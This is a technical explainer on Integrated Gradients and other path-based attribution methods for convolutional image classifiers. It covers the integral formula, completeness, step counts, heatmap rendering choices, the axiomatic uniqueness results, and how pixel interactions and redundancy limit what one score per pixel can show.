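# Path-based attribution for convolutional image classifiers: how pixel scores are computed, and why spatial structure makes them hard to get right

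## How does a path method turn a prediction into a score for every pixel?

An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each of its categories, such as "fireboat" or "giant panda". A path method explains one of those scores. It starts from a reference image, usually a black one, changes it gradually into the photograph, and records how much each pixel's change adds to the score along the way. The result is an attribution map, an array in the shape of the image with a number for every pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the best-known path method, Integrated Gradients (IG).

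A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, applies integrated gradients (IG) to a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. The water cannons and jets get the highest scores, and the boat itself gets lower ones. A developer might wonder how well the classifier would recognize a fireboat that isn't spraying water.

### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier receives a photograph as an array of numbers. Inception V1, the network in the tutorial, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each image is therefore 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, all between 0 and 1. The network outputs 1,001 scores, one for each class it learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

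Inception V1 is a convolutional network. Its first layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels across. Each filter slides over the image, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a feature map, which has high values wherever the local pattern fits the filter, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Between layers, the ReLU function sets negative values to zero, and pooling shrinks the maps by keeping one value, such as the largest, from each small window. The last layer combines the remaining values into one number per class, called the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

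Attribution methods can explain either a class's logit or its probability. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit as the class score, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) gives the usual reason, that logits avoid the flattening of the softmax. Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability, as does the TensorFlow tutorial. The two choices can give different maps, because a class's probability also rises when a rival class's logit falls.

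Every path method uses the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the class score changes as each pixel value changes slightly. Software can compute all 150,528 rates in a single backward pass through the network. The simplest attribution map is the gradient at the photograph. It shows how a small further change to each pixel would affect the score, but most people want to know how much each pixel matters to the score. A pixel can matter a great deal even when a small further change to it does nothing.

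Sundararajan and colleagues show that a gradient can fail to reflect an input's contribution, using a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because the output has saturated, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

Real classifiers saturate too, often at low brightness. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scales thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness and classifies them with an Inception network. For most of them, the probability of the top class levels off at about a fifth of full brightness. The outputs of the network's internal layers also level off, so the softmax is not the only cause. The score can level off well below its maximum, as the fireboat's probability does at around 40 percent.

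### Baseline, path and Integrated Gradients

A path method avoids relying on the gradient at one point by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the photograph. The baseline, written x′, is an image meant to stand for missing information. The path is a continuous series of images γ(α), where α runs from 0 to 1, γ(0) is the baseline and γ(1) is the photograph x. Writing F for the class score, the attribution to input number i is

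$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\;\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\;d\alpha .$$

The first factor is the gradient of the score with respect to input i at the current image on the path. The second is the rate at which that input is changing there. Their product is the rate at which the change in input i raises or lowers the score, and the integral adds up these effects along the path.

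IG is the case in which the path is a straight line, γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′). Each input then changes at a constant speed, x_i − x′_i, which comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\;d\alpha .$$

An IG score is the average gradient along the line times the pixel's total change in value. With a black baseline, the images on the line are the same photograph at increasing brightness.

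The scores add up to something definite. By the chain rule, the class score changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\;\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}.$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes the score at the end minus the score at the start, and the right side becomes the sum of the attributions:

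$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i A_i .$$

This property is called completeness. For example, if the logit for "fireboat" is 12 on the photograph and 1 on the black image, the 150,528 scores sum to 11. The argument holds for any smooth path, as long as the path crosses the kinks that ReLU puts into F rather than running along them. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself.

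Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, though, so saturation can still affect individual ones. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) splits the path for Inception-v3, a later network in the same family, into a stretch before the score levels off and a stretch after. The full IG map resembles the map from the flat stretch more closely than the map from the earlier one. This is consistent with completeness, because individual pixels can receive large positive and negative contributions on the flat stretch that cancel to a sum near zero.

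### A two-pixel example

Suppose an "image" has two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the class score is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 5\,\min(x_1,\,0.4) + 10\,\max(x_2 - 0.7,\,0).$$

Brightening the first pixel raises the score until the pixel's brightness reaches 0.4, and has no further effect after that. The second pixel affects the score only once its brightness passes 0.7. Both pixels are fully bright in the image, so the score is 2 + 3 = 5, and the black baseline scores 0. Because the pixels act separately, the correct attributions are 2 for the first and 3 for the second.

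The gradient at the image is 0 for the first pixel and 10 for the second, so it misses the first pixel's contribution. IG recovers this contribution by integrating the gradient along the straight line, where both pixels have brightness α. The first pixel's gradient is 5 while α is below 0.4 and 0 afterwards, so its integral is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The second pixel's gradient is 0 until α reaches 0.7 and 10 afterwards, so its integral is 10 × 0.3 = 3.

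For a real network nobody can write the integral down so easily, and software replaces it with an average over m images on the line, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Here is what that does to the example:

| Steps | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 3.75 | 5.63 |
| 64 | 1.95 | 3.13 | 5.08 |
| Exact | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With four steps, the total is 25 percent too high, and a user who compares it with F(x) − F(x′) will notice. With three steps, the first score is 17 percent too low and the second is 11 percent too high, but these errors cancel and the total is exactly right, so the same comparison does not reveal them.

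### How many steps are enough?

Each step requires one gradient computation, so using fewer steps saves computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the score difference, and they told developers to check this and add steps if the gap was larger. Current step counts are in the same range. Captum, a widely used attribution library, defaults to 50 steps for *Integrated Gradients* and reports the gap in the total, which it calls the "convergence delta", only if the user asks for it. The TensorFlow tutorial uses 240 steps for the fireboat, and the image experiments in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) use 200.

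Fifty steps may well be too few for a large network. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) measured the gap for Inception-v3 on roughly 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. With evenly spaced steps, the average relative error was 71 percent at 16 steps, 37 percent at 32, 17 percent at 64 and 6.6 percent at 128, still above the 5 percent mark. Much of the error comes from the part of the path at around a tenth of full brightness, where the picture first becomes visible to the network. The gradients change fastest there, but evenly spaced steps put few samples in that region. Moving the sample points towards it cut the error at 16 steps to 40 percent but made almost no difference at 128.

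The completeness gap can also understate the error in the pixel scores, as in the three-step row of the table. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the integral for the total. Swain and Singhi note that positive and negative errors in individual pixels partly offset each other in the sum, so the gap is only a lower bound on the combined error of the pixel scores.

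*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how loose that bound can be. It gives a way to compute IG exactly for networks made of piecewise-linear layers. Such a network is linear on each of a finite number of segments of the line, so its gradient is constant on each segment and the integral becomes a finite sum. For three networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the approximate scores were off by 24, 25 and 45 percent on average, even with enough steps for each test image's total to come out approximately right. Getting the scores themselves within 5 percent took between 137 and 269 steps on average with the usual left-hand sum, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, needed 92 to 223. The completeness check can give good evidence that a map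 needs more steps, but only weak evidence that it has enough.

### From scores to a picture

IG returns three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, but the displayed image needs a single colour per pixel. Methods for converting the three scores into one colour differ more than the finished images suggest.

If a pixel's red, green and blue values score +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, Captum adds them with their signs and by default then takes the absolute value, which gives the pixel a score of 0. The TensorFlow tutorial takes the absolute values first and then adds them, which gives 1.0. A medical-imaging library from the Frank Kramer Lab keeps the largest of the three, 0.5. Only the signed sum, without the absolute value, preserves completeness at the level of whole pixels.

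The sign of a score carries information. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and coloured positive scores green and negative ones red. The rims of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, which they took to suggest that the network attends to the lesion's boundary. Absolute values would have shown rim and interior as one bright patch. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* describes a default that shows only positive scores, which would have displayed the rims and left out the interiors.

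Clipping comes next, because a few extreme scores would otherwise leave the rest of the map nearly dark. Captum sets the highest scores, those that together make up 2 percent of the total, to full intensity and scales the rest to match. By default, Google Cloud hides scores below the 62nd percentile and above the 99.9th, which makes the map look cleaner regardless of how concentrated the scores are. A logarithmic scale instead makes faint scores easier to see. *Decoding Orbital Angular Momentum in Turbid Tissue-like Scattering Medium* (2025), which uses IG on a classifier of light-beam images, combines a log scale with absolute values and clipping at the 99th percentile.

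The colour that represents zero also depends on the scaling. *Visualizing Results*, a guide for the attribution library Zennit, describes two kinds. Symmetric scaling keeps zero at the neutral colour, while the other kind stretches the scores so that the lowest and highest fall at opposite ends of the colour range. If a map's scores run from −3 to 1, the second kind shows a pixel with a score of zero at three quarters of full intensity. Both kinds adjust to each image separately, so equally bright spots in two maps can stand for very different amounts of class score.

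### One number per pixel

A path method scores each pixel separately, but a convolutional network responds to arrangements of pixels. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) cites a unit in Inception V1 that detects cars. Windows above and wheels below excite the unit, but the same features in swapped positions inhibit it, so the effect of a wheel depends on where it sits in the arrangement. IG still has to give the wheel pixels and the window pixels separate scores, even when the response came from their relative positions. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between input features, and the TensorFlow tutorial lists the same limitation.

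## What do the axioms guarantee, and do they single out one path?

Much of IG's reputation rests on a theoretical argument. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to compare attribution methods by experiment but gave up because they could not tell whether a bad result came from the map, the classifier or the altered test images. Instead, they listed properties, called axioms, that any good method should have. They argued that only path methods have these properties, and that the straight line is the natural path. Both parts of the argument had gaps, which later authors have partly closed.

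### Six axioms

In the table, x is the photograph, x′ is the baseline, and A_i(F) is the score a method gives input i when explaining the class score F.

| Axiom | Requirement | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ only in input i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(F) ≠ 0 | Changing one pixel changes the "fireboat" score, so that pixel gets some credit |
| Dummy property | If F never varies with input i, then A_i(F) = 0 | A classifier crops off the border of every photograph, so border pixels score zero |
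| Implementation invariance | If F(z) = G(z) for every image z, then A(F) = A(G) | One network computes 2z and another z + z, and their maps agree |
| Linearity | A(aF + bG) = aA(F) + bA(G) | The map for the average of two classifiers is the average of their maps |
| Completeness | The A_i(F) sum to F(x) − F(x′) | The class score rises from 1 to 12, so the pixel scores sum to 11 |
| Symmetry | If swapping inputs i and j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then A_i(F) = A_j(F) | F depends only on x₁ + x₂ and both pixels go from 0 to 1, so they score the same |

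Most of these axioms follow from the path method formula. The formula uses F only through its gradient, so two networks that compute the same function get the same map. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, which gives linearity. The gradient with respect to an unused input is zero everywhere, which gives the dummy property.

Sundararajan and colleagues treated sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that this works only for monotone paths, on which no pixel's value both rises and falls. On such a path, a pixel with the same value in both images scores zero, so if only one pixel differs, it receives the whole difference in the model's output. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee this, because a rule that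 always assigns the whole difference to the top-left pixel is also complete, yet it gives zero to any other pixel that is the only one to differ.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that several rival methods each fail one of the axioms. The plain gradient fails sensitivity when the score saturates. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer, fail implementation invariance. They replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold, so the map can depend on how the network splits up its calculation.

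### From shared costs to pixel scores

The axioms come from economics. Suppose several towns share a water plant, town i demands an amount x_i, and F(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. A cost-sharing rule divides that cost among the towns. The rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 lets all demands grow from zero in proportion, and charges each town for the cost that its growing demand adds along the way. IG is the same rule with pixels in place of towns and a black image in place of zero demand.

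Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that a cost-sharing rule satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy property exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods.

The dummy property and linearity together imply that the score of pixel i can depend on F only through the gradient for pixel i. To see this, suppose F and G have the same gradient for pixel i everywhere. Then F − G never varies with pixel i, so the dummy property gives that pixel a score of zero for F − G, and linearity gives A_i(F) = A_i(G). In cost sharing the scores are also never negative, which makes each one a sum of gradients with positive weights at points between baseline and input. Completeness then requires the weights for different pixels to form a flow, like water moving from the baseline to the input, and such a flow splits into separate paths.

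According to Sundararajan and colleagues' summary of the theorem, only path methods satisfy the axioms. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, restate it in terms of weighted averages of path methods, and Friedman also stated it that way in a working paper. The difference matters because the Shapley–Shubik method, a well-known competitor of IG, is such an average. It switches pixels one at a time from their baseline values to their values in the photograph, and averages the results over every possible order.

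Shapley–Shubik also satisfies symmetry, but it can disagree with IG. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG gives x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller input along the whole straight path, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. They called the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective" and objected to Shapley–Shubik mainly on practical grounds. Switching pixels from baseline to input in a single order takes one run of the network per pixel, or 10,000 runs for a 100 × 100 image, and the partly switched images may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

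### The case for a straight line

Among single paths, symmetry narrows the choice. Suppose F = x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, draw the path inside a square. The first pixel's score is ∫ x₂ dx₁, the area under the path, and the second pixel's score is the area above it. The diagonal splits the square evenly, so each pixel scores 1/2. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3, even though the two pixels play identical roles in F.

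Even if a path weaves across the diagonal so that the two areas match, the scores differ for another symmetric function, one that changes only over a stretch where one pixel is ahead. Two pixels that start equal and end equal must therefore stay equal along the whole path.

This does not require a straight path. Most pairs of pixels in a photograph have different values, and symmetry places no condition on them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses this freedom to construct a curved path. From a black baseline, pixel i has brightness x_i·t^(x_i²) at time t. When a pixel with a final value of 1 has covered a sixteenth of its range, a pixel with a final value of 0.5 has covered half. Pixels with equal final values still move together, so the method satisfies all six axioms. For F = x₁x₂ and an image of (1, 0.5),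 it gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, whereas IG gives each pixel 0.25.

Lerma and Lucas had already built a similar counterexample. They call it artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it. Simplicity is a fair reason to keep IG as a default, but it doesn't show that the straight line is the only path that satisfies the axioms.

When two pixels are equal, the straight-line path runs along x₁ = x₂, where max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient. In a network with max pooling, such ties can occur in flat areas of a photograph, such as an overexposed sky. The IG formula is then undefined, so the map depends on how the software breaks the tie.

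### Networks are not cost functions

Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows, that the cost function has no kinks, and that the baseline is zero. All three assumptions can fail for an image classifier, because brightening a pixel may lower a class score, ReLU introduces kinks, and a user can choose any image as the baseline.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem's conclusion then fails too. For the same function, F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 0), their path brightens pixel 2, then brightens pixel 1, then darkens pixel 2. Pixel 1 scores 1 and pixel 2 scores −1. This method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. But brightening a pixel never lowers F, so no monotone path, or average of such paths, can produce a negative score. Similar problems invalidated two later uniqueness claims, one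 by Xu and colleagues (2020) about path methods and one by Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) about IG.

An extra axiom called non-decreasing positivity fixes this. It requires that no pixel get a negative score if moving pixels from the baseline towards the photograph can never lower F. This rules out the detour and makes Friedman's theorem usable again. A smooth F has a bounded gradient over the range of pixel values, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. The theorem applies to the sum, and by linearity the linear function's scores can then be subtracted. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, as long as the paths do not run along the kinks. They leave open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is at least an average of some paths, monotone or not.

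Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then repaired the argument for the straight line. They list several sets of conditions that only IG satisfies:

| Defining condition | What it requires | Also assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry with affine scale invariance | Changing the units of an input, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the scores alone | A single monotone path |
| Proportionality | If F depends only on the sum of the inputs, scores from a zero baseline are proportional to the input values | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance |
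| Symmetric monotonicity | If F responds to input i no more strongly than G responds to input j, then i gets no more credit per unit of change | Linearity, completeness, dummy property, non-decreasing positivity |
| Credit by powers | From a zero baseline, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ splits its value 100 to 1 | Smooth F, and scores that converge when polynomials approximate F |

The first row has the neatest proof. Affine scale invariance lets us measure each pixel on a scale from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the photograph, so the path must have the same shape for every photograph. Since all pixels start and end equal on that scale, symmetry requires them to stay equal along the whole path, which makes it straight.

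For images, though, the condition is stronger than it looks, because it also covers rescaling one pixel and not its neighbour. There is little reason to do that when all pixels share a unit. A map should stay the same when all pixel values go from a 0–255 scale to a 0–1 scale, but if we require only invariance to such common rescaling, the straight line is again one option among many. The curved path above also meets this weaker condition if its exponent uses each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change in the image.

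Proportionality has a similar weakness. It makes sense for investors who split a return according to the money they put in, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for attribution. They doubt there is a single best method, and suggest that the defining conditions show where IG is the right choice.

### Weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found another reasonable property, and it conflicts with completeness. A network of ReLU layers divides the space of images into regions, and within each region F(x) = w·x + b, with fixed weights w and a fixed bias b. Weak dependence requires a method to give the same map for every image in a region, based only on w and b. The gradient has this property, because it equals w. IG does not, as their example shows:

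$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1+3x_2 & \text{if } x_1,x_2\le 1\\ 3x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_1,x_2>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

From a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives scores of (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2), and (10, 6) at (4, 4). All three points lie in the region where f is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet the ranking of the two inputs flips.

No method can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence in general, because a map has too few numbers. For Inception V1, the linear function in one region has 150,528 weights and a bias, but a map has only 150,528 scores. Under weak dependence, some pairs of different functions must therefore share a map, which cannot account for the class scores of both. Srinivas and Fleuret use a broad form of completeness, which requires only that the score difference be recoverable from the two images and their maps. The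 exceptions they note are networks without biases and cases where the baseline lies in the same linear region as the photograph.

IG's scores in the example correctly divide up the climb from 0 to f(x), and the second input did contribute more of the early climb, so the result isn't simply an error in IG. Weak dependence concerns what the class score responds to at the photograph itself, which is a different question. Srinivas and Fleuret call the two notions global and local attribution, and their remedy gives scores to the network's biases as well as to the pixels.

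In *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues base a method, Local Path Integration (LPI), on the second exception. They take baselines from the photograph's neighbourhood, hoping that these lie in the same linear region as the photograph. In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023), Akhtar and Jalwana state as a proposition that path methods then satisfy both completeness and weak dependence.

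The claim is too strong. Inside one region the gradient is w all along the line, so pixel i scores w_i(x_i − x′_i), and the second factor still depends on the photograph and the baseline. In the example above, the image (4, 4) and the baseline (3.5, 1.5) share a region, but the inputs score 1.5 and 2.5, so the less influential one again gets the higher score. The proof by Yang and colleagues omits the factor x_i − x′_i. Using a baseline in the same region also loses the main benefit of a path, because every pixel scores zero if the classifier's output is flat there.

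In practice, LPI follows the theory only loosely. Yang and colleagues group the training images by their logits, into nine clusters for the VGG-16 network and seven for ResNet-34, and draw 20 baselines from the photograph's cluster. A cluster that holds a large share of ImageNet is far too varied to lie in one linear region.

They tested the maps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with insertion scores, where higher is better, and deletion scores, where lower is better. On ResNet-34, LPI scored 0.547 for insertion and 0.257 for deletion, against 0.489 and 0.425 for IG. The plain gradient had the best deletion score, 0.175, and IG did worse on deletion than random pixel scores, which got 0.356.

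Comparing the results with Expected Gradients, which draws its baselines from the whole training set, helps isolate the effect of staying in the neighbourhood. Expected Gradients scored 0.526 and 0.259 on ResNet-34, so most of the improvement over IG came without any restriction to neighbours. On VGG-16 the restriction helped more with insertion, raising the score from 0.443 to 0.487. These gains may well come from more suitable baselines, so they are weak evidence for the theory about linear regions.

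### Baseline, path and position

The axioms constrain how a method divides credit once the baseline and path are chosen, but they do not determine whether either choice suits the image. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ and the image is (1, 0.2). With a black baseline, IG gives scores of 1 and 0.2. With a white baseline, it gives 0 and −0.8. Both maps satisfy all six axioms, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders by absolute value.

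Cost sharing avoids this problem because zero demand clearly means that a town goes without the water. Akhtar and Jalwana note that vision has no unambiguous counterpart, since a black pixel can be part of what the classifier recognizes. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline and the path as separate assumptions and ask researchers to report both along with the attribution map.

The axioms also allow a path to pass through images unlike anything in the training set. A path that adapts to the classifier might avoid some of these images, but its attributions generally violate the linearity axiom, because two classifiers and their average can each have a different path.

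The axioms also don't depend on where a pixel is or which pixels are next to it. If someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way and rewires the classifier to undo the scrambling, IG gives each pixel the same score as before, and all six axioms still hold.

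## What happens to the credit when pixels matter only in combination?

Two pixels interact when their joint effect on the class score differs from the sum of their separate effects. The choice of path changes the attribution map only when pixels interact. Interactions also limit what a reader can learn from one score per pixel, because opposite kinds of interaction can produce identical scores.

### Why the path matters only when pixels interact

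Suppose a classifier adds up separate pixel effects, so that F(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ). The gradient for pixel i then depends only on that pixel's own value, and the path formula reduces to

$$A_i = \int_0^1 g_i'(\gamma_i)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i).$$

The result contains only the pixel's values in the photograph and the baseline, so every path between the two images gives the same map.

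For other classifiers, changing the path can change the pixel scores but not their total, which completeness fixes at F(x) − F(x′). If one pixel gains credit, the other pixels together lose the same amount. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) describe this effect as zero-sum in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*

With two pixels we can calculate how much credit moves. Draw both paths in a square, with pixel 1 on the horizontal axis and pixel 2 on the vertical axis, and suppose that one path runs above the other. If R is the region between them, then

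$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \iint_R \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\;dx_1\,dx_2 .$$

The mixed second derivative inside the integral measures how much the effect of one pixel changes as the other gets brighter. If it is zero everywhere, no credit moves between the two pixels. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where the gradient jumps, so the integral must include those jumps.

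### Both needed, or either enough

The class scores x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ both rise from 0 at a black baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an image of (1, 1). The first is above 0 only if both pixels are brighter than black, while the second reaches 1 if either pixel is fully bright.

On the straight line, both pixels have brightness α. The gradient for pixel 1 is α in the first case and 1 − α in the second, and both integrate to 1/2. If pixel 1 brightens first and pixel 2 follows, pixel 1 is credited with the change in the score from brightening it alone, and pixel 2 with the rest of the change.

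| | Both needed: x₁x₂ | Either suffices: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Class score with one pixel bright | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed second derivative | 1 | −1 |
| Straight line (IG) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Pixel 1 first | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Pixel 2 first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

IG's scores for the two pixels are the same whether the model needs both or either one is enough. If the pixels stood for a fireboat's hull and its water jets, hiding the jets would destroy the prediction in the first case and leave it intact in the second. A user could not tell from the map which to expect.

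Any method that satisfies symmetry and completeness gives the same scores for both functions. Both functions treat the two pixels alike, so symmetry requires equal scores, and completeness requires them to sum to 1, which leaves 1/2 for each pixel. Janzing and colleagues note that a feature's contribution depends on which features are already present, and the Shapley–Shubik method deals with this by averaging over all orders in which features can be added. Averaging the last two rows of the table gives each pixel 1/2 in both columns. A single order does distinguish the two functions, but only by giving different scores to pixels that the function treats alike.

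Interactions can also cancel out the scores. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a network to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. A simple formula for this is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. When both inputs are on, the output is 0 and IG gives each input a score of 0. IG gives the same scores when both inputs are off, so the scores don't distinguish two strong effects that cancel from no effect at all.

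### Patches and shapes

Photographs contain both kinds of dependency. Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, so a classifier can lose one without much effect. But a shape may be recognizable only when many of its pixels are visible together.

Suppose a patch of 100 pixels is all black in the baseline and fully bright in the photograph, and let m be the pixels' average brightness. One classifier detects a texture and scores min(2m, 1), so half the patch is enough for a full score. Another detects a complete shape and scores 10·max(m − 0.9, 0), so it needs more than 90 pixels to score above 0. Both scores go from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the photograph, and IG gives every pixel 0.01 in both cases, even though blackening ten pixels in the photograph would leave the texture score at 1 and reduce the shape score to 0.

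Some pixels of an object must matter to a good classifier, but each may matter very rarely. If we switch pixels from black to their final values one at a time, the class score has to rise at some point, and the pixel we switch at that point matters. If a classifier needs any 50 of the 100 pixels, a given pixel changes the result only when exactly 49 others came before it, which happens in 1% of random orders. Its average score is therefore 0.01, even though it contributes 0 in 99% of orders and 1 in the rest.

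Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between pairs of pixels directly. They replaced one pixel, the other, and then both with the average pixel value, and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert F(\text{all}) - F(\text{without } i) - F(\text{without } j) + F(\text{without both})\rVert}{\lVert F(\text{all})\rVert}.$$

They did this for 100 images each from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Pixels interacted less the farther apart they were. Pixels near an object's edge also interacted less with their neighbours than pixels deep inside the object did. They think this is probably because a changed pixel beside an edge blends in as if it were a compression artefact.

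The networks were vision transformers, which process an image in patches, so the pattern may differ in convolutional networks. The measure also ignores the sign of the interaction. It equals 1 for both columns of the table above, so it can locate interactions but can't distinguish redundant pixels from pixels that have an effect only together.

### Duplicated pixels

Redundancy also distorts rankings. Suppose ten pixels carry the same evidence, worth 1 in total whether one or all of them are visible, and an eleventh carries separate evidence worth 0.05. IG gives each of the ten pixels 0.1 and the eleventh 0.05. Keeping only the ten highest-scored pixels therefore retains every copy of the shared evidence but discards the separate evidence.

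In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that if a model uses a group of features only through their maximum, IG from a zero baseline gives them all equal scores. The proof needs a convention for ties, where IG is undefined. A smooth form of redundancy, such as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, avoids this problem.

They also bound the gap between a pixel's IG score and its solo effect, meaning the change in class score when that pixel alone moves from baseline to photograph. With every pixel rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap is at most

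$$\frac{1}{2}\,\max_{w,\,i}\,\Big|\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial^2 F(w)}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}\Big| .$$

The two basic cases reach this limit. A pixel's solo effect is 0 when both pixels are needed and 1 when either suffices, while IG gives it 1/2 in both cases. For a photograph, the sum covers 150,527 other inputs, so many weak interactions can add up to a large gap between the solo effect and the IG score.

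Greedy PIG addresses this by working in rounds. It computes IG, selects the highest-scored features, and sets them to their photograph values in the baseline. Then it computes IG again for the remaining features. In the example with eleven pixels, selecting one copy reduces the scores of the other nine to zero, so the next round selects the pixel with the separate evidence.

The method also distinguishes the two basic cases. If it selects pixel 1 in the first round, the final scores are (1/2, 1) when both pixels are needed and (1/2, 0) when either suffices. These scores sum to 1.5 and 0.5, but the class score rises by 1 in both cases, so the method violates completeness. It also violates symmetry because it has to select one of two equal pixels first.

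On 1,466 ImageNet photographs, Axiotis and colleagues kept only the highest-scored features and tracked the probability of the top class as they kept more. The area under the median curve was 0.85 for Greedy PIG and 0.26 for IG, with about 2,000 gradient steps for each method. Greedy PIG scored higher partly because it selects features so that a few of them keep the probability high, which is what this test measures. A separate test on 25 grids of four photographs checked whether most of the top features for a class fell in that class's photograph. Greedy PIG passed 83 percent of the time and IG 66 percent.

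Axiotis and colleagues say they aim to find a small set of features. For a user who wants every pixel that carries the evidence, equal scores for all copies would be right. Greedy PIG may score a pixel at zero only because it has already selected another pixel that carries the same evidence.

### IG takes no account of adjacency

The fact that scrambling the pixels leaves IG's scores unchanged has a short proof. Let P be a fixed shuffle of the pixel positions. Apply it to the photograph and the baseline, and replace the classifier F with G(z) = F(P⁻¹z), which unshuffles its input before classifying it. The straight line from Px′ to Px is the shuffled version of the old line. By the chain rule, ∇G(Pz) = P∇F(z), so the gradients are also the old ones in shuffled positions. Writing ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

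$$\mathrm{IG}(Px, Px', G) = P(x-x') \odot \int_0^1 P\,\nabla F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha = P\,\mathrm{IG}(x,x',F).$$

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) states this behaviour as an axiom, and all the attribution and interaction methods compared in the paper satisfy it.

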